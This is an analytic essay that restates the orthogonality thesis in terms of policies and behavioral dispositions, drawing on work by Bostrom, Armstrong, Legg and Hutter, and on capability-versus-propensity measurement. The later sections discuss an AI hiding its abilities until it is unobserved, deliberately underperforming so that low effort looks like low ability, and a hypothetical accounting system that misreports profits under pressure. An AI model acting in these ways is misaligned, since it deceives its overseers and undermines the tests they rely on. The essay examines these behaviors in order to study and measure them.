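# The orthogonality thesis restated for behavioral dispositions instead of utility functions

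## The original thesis and its assumption that AI systems have final goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an artificial agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently. A machine far more intelligent than any human could have the final goal of curing diseases, or of making as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, and he qualifies both parts of the claim with the words "more or less".

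"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom claims that if intelligence is plotted on one axis of a graph and goals on the other, nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. His deliberately silly examples include an AI whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates the decimal places of pi forever.

Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This includes skill at getting what one already wants, but not judgment about what is worth wanting. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers build good values into it. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this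 irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because his argument requires only that such a man could still be a superb planner. Someone who insists that real intelligence includes moral insight is using the word in a different sense, so their claim does not by itself contradict his thesis.

The phrase "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treats these as weak constraints. A caveat that he puts in a footnote matters more: the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and it does not follow that anyone would find it easy to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal, even after learning how to build the intelligence. (He does suspect that a machine that values only the digits of pi would be easier to build than one that values human welfare.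 That is a separate guess about engineering, and the thesis could be true even if the guess were wrong.)

### Final goals, utility functions, policies and dispositions

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, which uses "terminal" for "final", illustrates the distinction with chocolate and cars. People who enjoy chocolate need no further reason to eat it, but people usually open car doors and get into cars because they want to be somewhere else.

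A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent with such a function picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three numbers are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella yields 4.4 and taking it yields 4, so the walker leaves it at home. The numbers therefore represent how much the walker prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order of preference.

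A policy, usually written π, is a complete rule that maps what a system has observed and done so far to what it does next. The walker's policy is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half under the first set of numbers, or above two thirds under the second. Another walker might follow the one-half rule out of habit, because a parent drilled it in, without ever weighing anything. The two walkers would then have the same policy, but only the first would have derived it from a utility function.

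A disposition is a stable feature of a thing, defined by what it would do if certain conditions held. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, use the usual philosophical example of a wine glass, which is fragile even while it stands untouched in the cupboard because it would very probably break if something struck it hard enough. Caution in a person is also a disposition, and many different policies about umbrellas, ladders and money could count as cautious. Researchers who test AI systems sort dispositions into capabilities and propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do.

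### Weak and strong forms

Bostrom's sentence leaves open how much the thesis asserts beyond bare possibility. The clearest answer is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article written for the now-defunct website Arbital and now hosted on the Alignment Forum, which separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself: "the agent is as tractable as the goal."

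His argument for the strong form asks us to suppose that an alien credibly offered humans a million dollars for every paperclip. Humans would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a given policy would produce and looking for a policy that produces many. Neither task gets harder for an agent that wants the paperclips themselves instead of the money, so such an agent could be at least as good at making them as the paid human. The strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by understanding itself too poorly to notice that the pursuit was pointless, because having the goal would then require it to be less intelligent.

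Yudkowsky excludes logically impossible goals from the thesis, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. For the remaining goals, he claims that at least one suitable agent exists among all possible designs, not that every design can hold every goal. AIXI-tl, for example, is a theoretical agent that can pursue only goals defined as functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to adapt to pursue a goal about diamonds in the outside world, but this doesn't contradict the thesis because a different design could hold that goal.

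The weak form of the thesis is the claim that a given combination of intelligence and goal can exist. The strong form concerns the thinking such an agent has to do, and it extends naturally to the claim that the combination is no harder to build than its parts. People also mistake the thesis for a statistical claim that intelligence and goals do not correlate among the systems actually built, which neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky asserts. If every company able to build a very intelligent machine also took care to make it kind, intelligence and kindness would go together in practice, while the claims about possibility and difficulty of building stayed true.

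Human cases make the statistical reading somewhat intuitive. *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defense of the thesis by Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, opens with a list of scientists that includes the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became a terrorist. Armstrong treats them only as a hint, which seems right, because a handful of biographies could not establish that intelligence and goals are independent even among humans. The rest of the paper does not rely on these examples.

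### The inference it blocks

Writers on AI risk care about the thesis because it blocks a step that many people find natural, from "this machine is very intelligent" to "therefore it will be benevolent". An earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, *General purpose intelligence*, names its target in an opening note: the instinctive thought that "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". Armstrong's ambition there is modest, to make people who think this argue for it instead of assuming it. Bostrom's conclusion has the same shape. We "cannot blithely assume", he writes, that a superintelligence will share the values that people associate with wisdom, benevolent concern for others among them. (He also argues that this would hold even if there were moral facts that moved anyone who fully grasped them.)

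A single possible exception refutes the claim that every highly intelligent agent is benevolent, so the possibility reading is enough here. It does not refute the claim that clever machines will *probably* be kind, because an unkind machine can be possible but unlikely. Recent statements of the thesis tend to be consistent with this limit. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents the thesis as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, whether that is human welfare or an aversion to power. Yudkowsky points out that the thesis is both good and bad news, since a nice AI is possible, but an AI that its makers have botched "will not automatically decide to be nice instead".

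*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation of intelligence from values. The paper argues that the intelligence evolution produces is "inherently value-laden", since organisms learn the things that help them stay alive and thrive. This criticism of the thesis concerns how minds have arisen so far. It counts against the statistical reading for evolved creatures, and it would count against the no-extra-cost reading if every workable route to intelligence had to resemble evolution. To refute the possibility reading, a critic would have to show that no route to intelligence could produce a different result. Even an intelligence shaped by an organism's needs would be shaped by its own needs, which would not make it benevolent.

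### Systems with no separate goal to point to

Everything so far assumes that the agent has a final goal. Writers in this field had doubts about that from early on, and one of those doubts appears in Bostrom's paper. While arguing that the thesis does not depend on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate, Bostrom imagines a cognitive system so alien that it contains "no clear functional analogues" of human beliefs and desires. He says the thesis could still be true if someone could build that system so that it was "motivated to pursue any given final goal". But he does not say what would make it true that a system with nothing like a desire had one final goal rather than another. The obvious candidate is the system's behavior.

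In the wiki entry *Terminal Value*, last revised in March 2014, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek warn that the concept of terminal value is "not usefully applicable" to all AIs, and add that nobody knows how well it applies to living things. The blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* makes the point with a robot programmed only to find things that look blue and fire a laser at them. The robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", though an onlooker would probably credit it with the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world. If there was a goal, it belonged to the agency that wanted enemies in blue uniforms shot, and it was lost once the programmers had turned it into code.

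Armstrong calls a utility function prescriptive if programmers write it into an AI. The thesis is trivially true for such an AI, since the programmers could replace the function and leave the planning machinery alone. A descriptive utility function is only an observer's summary of preferences that the system holds in some other form, so there may be no function to replace. He notes that many designs "are not utility function based, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms, or humans". When he turns to human-level AI, he therefore stops assuming "clear and separate utility functions". He points to the range of human motives, from those of religious saints to those of serial killers, and suggests that engineers could copy any of these into a machine and push it further with rewards. He also imagines an AI made of two programs, where the first checks progress toward some goal and punishes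 the second for falling short, much as a gunman directs a hostage. Both methods get an agent to pursue a goal without first locating a goal inside it.

His draft points out that if an agent makes only finitely many decisions, an observer can always find some utility function that those decisions maximize. One such function assigns 1 to exactly the decisions the agent makes and 0 to any others, which makes even the blue-shooting robot a maximizer. This does little to resolve the difficulty, because one has to know all the decisions before writing the function down, so it can't be used to predict any of them. The published paper replaces this passage with an argument about reward signals.

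Armstrong, a leading defender of the thesis, was already defining goals by behavior. In a footnote, he concedes that deciding whether a thing has goals is "very tricky", but says that, informally, an agent has them if it "achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions". If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. The footnote doesn't mention desires or anything else inside the agent. It describes a disposition, since it concerns what the agent *would* bring about from starting points most of which never occur.

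Armstrong's test for a goal is both too broad and too narrow. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl passes the test because it always comes to rest at the bottom, but few people would say that the marble has a goal. The test also excludes dispositions such as honesty, and these omissions matter more for AI. An honest witness tells the truth at every trial, but the outcomes have little in common, since one truthful answer frees a defendant and another convicts one. Honesty therefore fails the test, although it is a stable disposition and people who rely on an AI system will want to know whether the system has it.

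Neural networks were one of several awkward cases Armstrong listed, but they are now the ordinary way to build a capable AI. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes a final goal into it, and whether it has goals anyway is disputed. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls it contentious whether AI systems really have mental states, and treats them as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions *as if* they had beliefs and goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a stronger case that language agents have goals. These agents are programs that add a memory and a planning routine to a language model. The makers of one such agent gave it a starting description that included the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party. It is hard to explain what connects the many conversations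 it had that day without attributing that aim to it.

Even there, the goal came from a note in plain English, and a different note would presumably have produced a different goal. We can learn little from the party about how the underlying network tends to behave across different notes. Voudouris and colleagues argue that researchers can measure such a tendency without understanding its mechanism, by holding the system fixed and varying its circumstances, just as one can find the force that breaks a glass without knowing its chemistry. They admit that there is no mature theory yet of which circumstances matter for AI. But researchers can ask how a network's behavior varies with its capability, and whether greater capability rules out any kind of behavior, without first deciding whether the network wants anything.

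## Stating the thesis over policies, and why the simplest statement fails

The orthogonality thesis has no standard statement over policies. The simplest version replaces "final goal" with "policy" in Bostrom's sentence, so that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any policy. This version is false, although it has the advantage that every AI system has a policy, including those in which nobody can find a final goal. Explaining why it is false requires working out how policies relate to goals and to intelligence.

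### Policies as functions

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, picture an agent and an environment taking turns. At each step the agent chooses an action from a finite set A, and the environment returns a percept from a finite set E, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. A history is the record of everything that has passed between them so far. A policy is then a function from histories to actions:

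π: (A × E)* → A

The star means "any finite number of rounds", so π(h) is the agent's action after any finite history h. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) also allows policies that choose actions at random, with a fixed probability for each action after each history.

One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins each round and the player wins a dollar by guessing how many will land heads. One policy is to guess "one" every time, the best guess if the coins are fair. A more careful player also starts with "one", but keeps count of the results and switches to "two" if the coins seem to favor heads. With fair coins, the two players will probably make the same guesses throughout the game. They still have different policies, because they would guess differently after, for example, twenty double heads in a row.

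A policy includes what a system would do in circumstances that never arise, which makes it more like a disposition than a record of behavior. Even a simple system's policy has to specify a lot. Suppose a system has two possible actions, can receive two possible percepts, and acts only three times. There is one history before its first action (the empty one), 4 before its second and 16 before its third. A deterministic policy picks an action for each of these 21 histories, so there are 2²¹, or about two million, such policies. A system that follows its policy can encounter only 7 of the 21 histories, because the other 14 contain an action it would not have taken.

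### Every policy maximizes some utility function

Plenty of systems seem to act without maximizing anything, so one might expect a thesis about policies to be broader than a thesis about utility functions. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a short construction that shows otherwise. Take any deterministic policy π, however odd, and assign a utility to each action a after each history h:

U(h, a) = 1 if π(h) = a, and 0 otherwise

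The utility of a whole run is the sum of the utilities of its steps. An agent that follows π for ten steps gets 10. An agent that departs from π at any step gets nothing for that step, so it gets at most 9. No policy does better than π, so π maximizes U. The argument doesn't depend on which policy π is, so it works for every deterministic policy. Armstrong's draft used much the same construction for a finite list of decisions. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, notes that others had made the observation before him.

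Suppose a robot only twitches. It has two actions, twitching and keeping still, and π(h) is "twitch" for every h. U gives 1 to each twitch and 0 to each pause, so the robot is a perfect maximizer of expected utility. If it instead twitches left and right in an irregular sequence, U copies that sequence. Like the function in Armstrong's draft, U is useless for prediction.

A robot that *wanted* to twitch as much as possible would be a different machine and perhaps a dangerous one, since it would have a reason to guard its power supply. The construction needs a small change to distinguish these two robots. Suppose the owner will switch the robot off after three steps unless it spends its first step locking the door. Plain twitching scores 3 points. Locking the door scores nothing on the first step, but if the robot can then twitch for nine more steps, it scores 9, so plain twitching no longer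 maximizes U. The fix is to define U so that it gives no points from the first departure from π onward. Locking the door then scores 0, and plain twitching is the best policy again.

(Random policies are slightly different. If a player chooses rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, its expected utility is the average of three numbers, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. The random policy can therefore tie for best, but it can never be the only best policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives this example for reward functions.)

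If any utility function is allowed, then the utility-function version of the thesis already covers every policy. But this means anything can count as a goal, which can make the thesis empty. A similar case appears in Häggström (2021), *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström, a mathematician, why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it met a worthier goal, by some standard of worthiness, and then pursuing that.

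The answer is consistent, and Häggström argues separately that a real paperclip maximizer would usually resist the switch, because switching would mean fewer paperclips. But a defender of the thesis could give the same answer about any behavior. If every conversion to kindness is explained as the pursuit of an older, more complicated goal, nothing a machine does could count against the thesis, and the thesis doesn't help us predict what machines will do.

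To avoid this, we have to restrict the utility functions. A common restriction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at one moment, and not on how it got that way. For example, a collector might trade a stamp and a dollar for a coin, then the coin and a dollar for a medal, then the medal and a dollar for the original stamp. These trades can maximize a utility function over histories. But if utility depends only on the current state and increases with money, they are worse than not trading, because the collector ends up with the same stamp and three dollars less.

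Restricting the function to snapshots does not by itself rule out twitching. A function that gives every snapshot the same number is still a function over snapshots, and every policy maximizes it, twitching included. The function must also rank the policy above its alternatives, and twitching then fails wherever it leaves the world just as keeping still would. The restriction also excludes some goals that people plainly have. Someone who wants to keep her promises cares whether she promised the $20 she is handing over, but a snapshot of the handover may look the same either way.

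### What rewards over states can and cannot capture

Engineers normally work under a restriction of this kind when they train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They use Markov rewards, which can depend only on the current state, the action taken there and the state that follows. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. In their setup, Alice has a task in mind and writes down a reward, and Bob learns to maximize it. In one version, Alice's task is a set of acceptable policies, each of which picks its action from the current state alone. She succeeds if exactly those policies are optimal under her reward.

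Alice can make any single policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for any other action. This is Shah's function with states in place of histories. She can't always make it the *only* optimal policy, because another policy may differ from it only in a state that Bob never reaches, in which case both earn the same reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses this exception too.

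Sets of policies cause more serious trouble. Suppose Bob alternates between a left room and a right room, whatever he does, and can press a red or a green button in each. Alice wants him to press the same color in both rooms and does not care which color it is. (Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which Bob must take different actions in the two states. Swapping the labels on the buttons in one room turns one task into the other.) Bob has four possible policies, and these are their rewards for one visit to each room:

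| Left room | Right room | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | L(red) + R(red) |
| green | green | L(green) + R(green) |
| red | green | L(red) + R(green) |
| green | red | L(green) + R(red) |

The two same-color totals add up to L(red) + L(green) + R(red) + R(green), and so do the two mixed totals. If the same-color policies tie for best with 10 each, the mixed policies must also total 20. Neither can have more than 10, so each has exactly 10, and all four policies are optimal. Alice cannot make both same-color policies beat both mixed ones even if the same-color policies don't have to tie with each other, because their sum would then be larger than the mixed sum. Discounting later rewards makes no difference, since it only multiplies every reward in the right room by the same factor. Abel and colleagues show that no choice of rewards captures the task, however the actions move Bob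 between the states.

Alice fails because the reward for pressing red in the right room can't depend on what Bob pressed in the left one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the exact rule. A set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if each state can be given a list of permitted actions such that the set contains every policy that chooses only from those lists, and no others. In the two rooms there are three possible lists per room (red, green, or either), so there are nine such sets. Four policies make fifteen non-empty sets, and the remaining six are not the optimal set for any Markov reward. The problem also arises outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly every condition they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express.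 Rewards could express a smaller share of the sets as the acceptable policies became less alike.

A reward maximizer could show any of the behaviors in this example. Pressing red in both rooms is optimal for some reward, and so is pressing green in both. But no Markov reward singles out consistency, which here means pressing the same color in both rooms, whichever color that is. This matters for a thesis about dispositions because many traits that people care about have the same form. A fair examiner, for example, may be strict or lenient, as long as the standard is the same for every candidate.

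Alice can get around this by changing what counts as a state. If the state of the right room includes a record of the button Bob pressed in the left one, she can reward him for matching it, and the reward is Markov again. But if she keeps adding records until the state contains the whole history, Shah's construction applies again and every policy has its own reward. The strength of the utility-function version therefore depends on how much of the past its defenders allow a state to include.

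### One policy, many goals

Even people who agree on which reward functions to consider cannot infer the right one from an agent's behavior alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, so p(R) = π, and it contains all of the agent's skill and mistakes. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

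Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives at least three pairs for the twitching robot. The robot may want nothing and twitch anyway. It may want to twitch and act on that desire. Or it may hate twitching but always take the action it likes least. All three pairs predict the same behavior in every situation, so further observation can't decide between them, even for an observer who knows the entire policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

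Choosing the simplest hypothesis often works when several scientific hypotheses fit the data, but it does not identify the right pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Any program that prints a pair needs only a small addition to print the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. These pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits, whatever the agent's true planner and reward are. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite.

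The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer is a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would call correct is more complex than the degenerate ones. They have no proof of this, but they point to how detailed human error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce details like these. They explain that people can still attribute goals to each other because they share assumptions about reasonable behavior that they did not learn from observation.

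The theorem that any reward fits any policy is much weaker than the orthogonality thesis, though the two sound a little alike. The theorem allows any planner that maps the reward to the policy, including one that is very bad at achieving the reward. Someone could insist that the twitching robot wants to cure diseases, but the robot would not be an example of great intelligence applied to medicine. An observer who knows the robot's whole policy may be unable to tell what it wants, but can tell how well it would do at curing diseases.

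### Why a policy fixes a level of intelligence

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Häggström argues that this instrumental kind of intelligence is the only kind that the standard argument for AI risk needs, including the part of it that relies on the orthogonality thesis. Legg and Hutter turn the definition into a formula for the intelligence of a policy π:

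Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The environments are all those that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen reference machine, so each extra bit halves the weight of an environment. Suppose there were just two environments, with programs of 2 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4 and 1/32. A policy with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one scores about 0.203. A policy with expected rewards of 0.2 and 0.9 scores only about 0.078.

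A system that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played superb chess, also scores low, because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher than Deep Blue. AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run, has the highest score. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

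The formula matters for the thesis because the only fact about a system it uses is the system's policy. Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings. Each policy therefore has exactly one score, and two systems with the same policy share that score even if one is a neural network and the other is a person pushing buttons.

The one-word change to Bostrom's sentence therefore makes it false. The twitching policy could be combined with superintelligence only if it scored near the maximum, but its score is fixed at whatever twitching earns. If policies replace goals on Bostrom's graph, each policy can occupy only one point, at a single level of intelligence. This rules out nearly all the combinations, which is too many exceptions for the phrase "more or less" to cover.

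The original thesis avoids this because a single final goal is compatible with many policies. A beginner and a grandmaster both want to win at chess, but they play different moves. The beginner can become more intelligent while keeping the same goal, but only by changing policy. The utility-function version would have the same problem if "having" a utility function only meant behaving in the way that maximizes it. Shah's construction would then supply a utility function for each policy, so "any intelligence with any utility function" would fail along with "any intelligence with any policy".

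A critic could object that scores on Legg and Hutter's measure depend heavily on the reference machine, as Leike and Hutter prove. For any computable policy, they construct a machine that gives great weight to a particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first departure. A suitable machine can bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the top score and AIXI arbitrarily close to the bottom. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the measure favors agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments need programs of more than 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones that need fewer.

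These are good reasons to distrust the numbers, but they don't make the simple restatement work. A badly chosen machine gives silly scores, but it still gives each policy only one. The same is true of any other measure that depends only on how a system would behave, since a system's policy is its behavior under all possible histories.

A different reply is that intelligence might be hidden. The twitching robot might contain an excellent model of the world that never influences its movements. Shah thinks a system like this could in principle count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might have intelligence it never uses, but they call such intelligence "unobservable" and of no practical consequence. If we do count it, any level of intelligence can go with any policy, because the intelligence need not affect the policy. The thesis would then be true, but it would have no bearing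 on what powerful machines might do. An AI that conceals its abilities is different because it would use them after *some* history, perhaps one in which nobody is watching any longer, and its policy covers that history too.

Policies that behave very differently can get almost the same score. Suppose two policies act identically until some long and unusual run of events, such as one that ends with the system in charge of a power station, and that the weighted average probability of that run across environments is one in a million. Because the total reward in any environment is at most 1, the two scores can differ by at most one in a million, even if one policy then keeps the station running and the other sells its turbines. A restatement of the thesis could therefore be true if it lets part of a system's behavior vary while holding fixed whatever determines its success at tasks. Propensities,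 as opposed to capabilities, are the natural candidates for the part that varies.

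## Telling what a system can do from what it tends to do

Restating the thesis so that propensities vary while capability stays fixed requires a way to tell the two apart, which is difficult because both show up only in behavior. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer may be unable to find the right one, or it may tend to answer questions of that kind wrongly. Capabilities and propensities are both dispositions. Philosophers have argued about what a disposition is since the early twentieth century, and some of their puzzle cases apply almost unchanged to AI systems.

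### Fragile glasses that would not break

The simplest account of dispositions is that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Philosophers call this the simple conditional analysis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among its supporters.

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, argues against the simple analysis with a story about a sorcerer who protects a glass. The sorcerer leaves the glass unchanged, but if anyone struck it, he would instantly cast a spell to toughen it before it could break. The glass would therefore not break if struck. But it is an exact duplicate of other, fragile glasses, and Lewis assumes that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He concludes that this glass is fragile too, so the simple analysis is wrong. A more realistic example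 is a live wire protected by a fast circuit breaker. The wire is disposed to electrocute anyone who touches it, but the breaker would cut the current in time.

The sorcerer's spell would remove the fragility. Padding around a glass leaves it fragile but prevents it from breaking, and philosophers call such an obstacle a mask. Lewis's analysis handles the spell better than the padding. He proposes that a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property that would combine with a blow to cause breaking, provided the glass kept that property for long enough. The sorcerer's glass meets this condition. The padded glass does not, because it keeps all its properties throughout the blow and still doesn't break. Some philosophers accept this awkward result. Choi and Gundersen, for example, hold that a padded glass is not disposed to break when struck, only when struck without its padding.

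A language model might readily write instructions for a weapon, while a filter that the company built into the product deletes them before any user sees them. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a fragile glass in a protective box, and they advise researchers to specify whether they are measuring the glass alone or the glass and box together. Neither choice is wrong in general, but they point out that a hard enough shake can still break a glass in its box, so safety testers have reason to examine the model as well as the product. The choice also matters to anyone looking for examples of highly capable systems that are harmless, since a harmless product may contain a harmful model.

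The simple analysis also has trouble explaining how one glass can be more fragile than another, since a glass either would break if struck or would not. Manley and Wasserman therefore propose that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which something strikes it. A more fragile glass breaks in more of these cases. The padded glass also counts as fragile, because most of the cases involve no padding. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there are infinitely many cases and no agreed way to weigh them. The same problem affects propensities. If a system lies to one user in a thousand, but always lies when a user asks about its mistakes, then whether it is honest on the whole depends on how much weight those conversations get.

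### Demands and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues avoid reducing a disposition to one proportion. They describe it with a response function, which gives the probability of a behavior in each context:

p(v | c, s)

Here v is the behavior, c is the context and s is the system's own properties. (They write π for the context, but π is the policy in this report.) They distinguish two kinds of contextual features. Task demands make a behavior harder or easier to carry out, and incentives make the system more or less inclined to attempt it. A capability is a disposition whose probability varies with demands, and a propensity is one whose probability varies with incentives.

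Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as their example of a capability. A tester would vary the number of steps in a problem, the number of digits and the amount of carrying, and record how often the system gets the right answer. For a propensity, the tester would vary whether the user offers a moral justification, whether the user seems vulnerable or in a hurry, and whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. None of these changes makes a reply harder to write, but each could make the system more likely to write it. Both examples are sketches without data. They present the propensity example as a measurement of honesty, but the tester would record whether the system gives advice it is supposed to withhold, and a scrupulously honest system might give that advice.

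They contrast this method with reporting an average score, such as 62.5% on a set of mathematics problems. Reporting such a score is like measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and several marked tubes of unknown liquids. If five of the eight responded, we could report the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to get a higher figure, but the figure would also depend on which objects we happened to use.

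Two systems can have the same capabilities but different propensities, as an invented example shows. Suppose that both keep a company's accounts, and that each solves a problem of difficulty d with probability σ(5 − d). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is 0, so both systems solve problems of difficulty 3 with probability σ(5 − 3), or about 0.88. If a manager presses them to overstate the profits with pressure of strength q, one, the pliable system, misreports with probability σ(q − 1), and the other, the resistant system, with probability σ(q − 6).

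| | Solves a problem of difficulty 3 | Solves a problem of difficulty 5 | Misreports at pressure 1 | Misreports at pressure 3 | Misreports at pressure 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliable system | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Resistant system | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

No test of accounting problems could distinguish the two systems, but at pressure 3 one misreports almost every time and the other almost never does. The resistant system still misreports half the time at pressure 6, so its response function describes it more fully than the word "honest" would.

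Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities and propensities "conceptually independent". Each is defined without reference to the other, so the definitions allow any capability to go with any propensity. This suggests a dispositional version of the orthogonality thesis, in which more or less any level of capability can coexist with more or less any disposition profile, meaning the whole set of a system's propensities. This version is a reconstruction. Voudouris and colleagues are concerned with measurement and do not assert it. Conceptual independence would not be enough to prove it, because two concepts can be independent even if some combinations never occur. For example, height and weight are independent concepts, but no adult is two meters tall and weighs one kilogram.

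Demands and incentives can also be hard to separate. A tight deadline makes an accounting problem harder and also gives a system a reason to invent the figures. Voudouris and colleagues accept that more than two kinds of contextual feature may be useful, and mention the time available for deliberation as a possible addition.

### Low effort looks like low ability

A more serious difficulty arises even when demands and incentives are easy to separate. Suppose a system would solve 88% of problems at difficulty 3 if it attempted them all, but it attempts only half and writes nonsense for the rest, so it scores 0.44. A weaker system that attempts every problem, and solves those of difficulty d with probability σ(2.76 − d), also scores 0.44 at difficulty 3.

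Varying the difficulty may not distinguish the two systems. It would if the stronger system attempted half the problems at every level, because it would never score above 50%, while the weaker system would approach 100% on very easy problems. But the share of problems the stronger system attempts may depend on difficulty. If it attempts 87% at difficulty 1, 50% at difficulty 3 and 19% at difficulty 5, its scores match the weaker system's at all three levels. For every other level, there is also an attempt rate that would produce a match, so the two systems can have identical scores at every difficulty.

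Varying the incentives may help testers distinguish weak ability from low effort. If rewarding correct answers raises the score, low effort was at least part of the explanation. If the score stays the same, the system may be weak, or the reward may have no effect on it. How testers define difficulty also matters. Voudouris and colleagues warn against calling a problem difficult merely because systems tend to fail it. By that definition, a question that most systems avoid answering would count as hard.

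This problem affects what the thesis means as well as how to test it. If capability were measured success, as it is in Legg and Hutter's formula, a propensity to hold back would lower capability by definition. The dispositional version would then be false for any profile that included enough holding back, so it needs a definition of capability that accounts for effort.

### What a system would do if it tried

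In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They borrow the idea from philosophical accounts of human ability and illustrate it with Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin still has this ability when the lights are too dim for him to use it. But he could also sort a whole collection correctly without having the ability, perhaps by memorizing those particular vases or by separating the worn ones from the well-kept ones.

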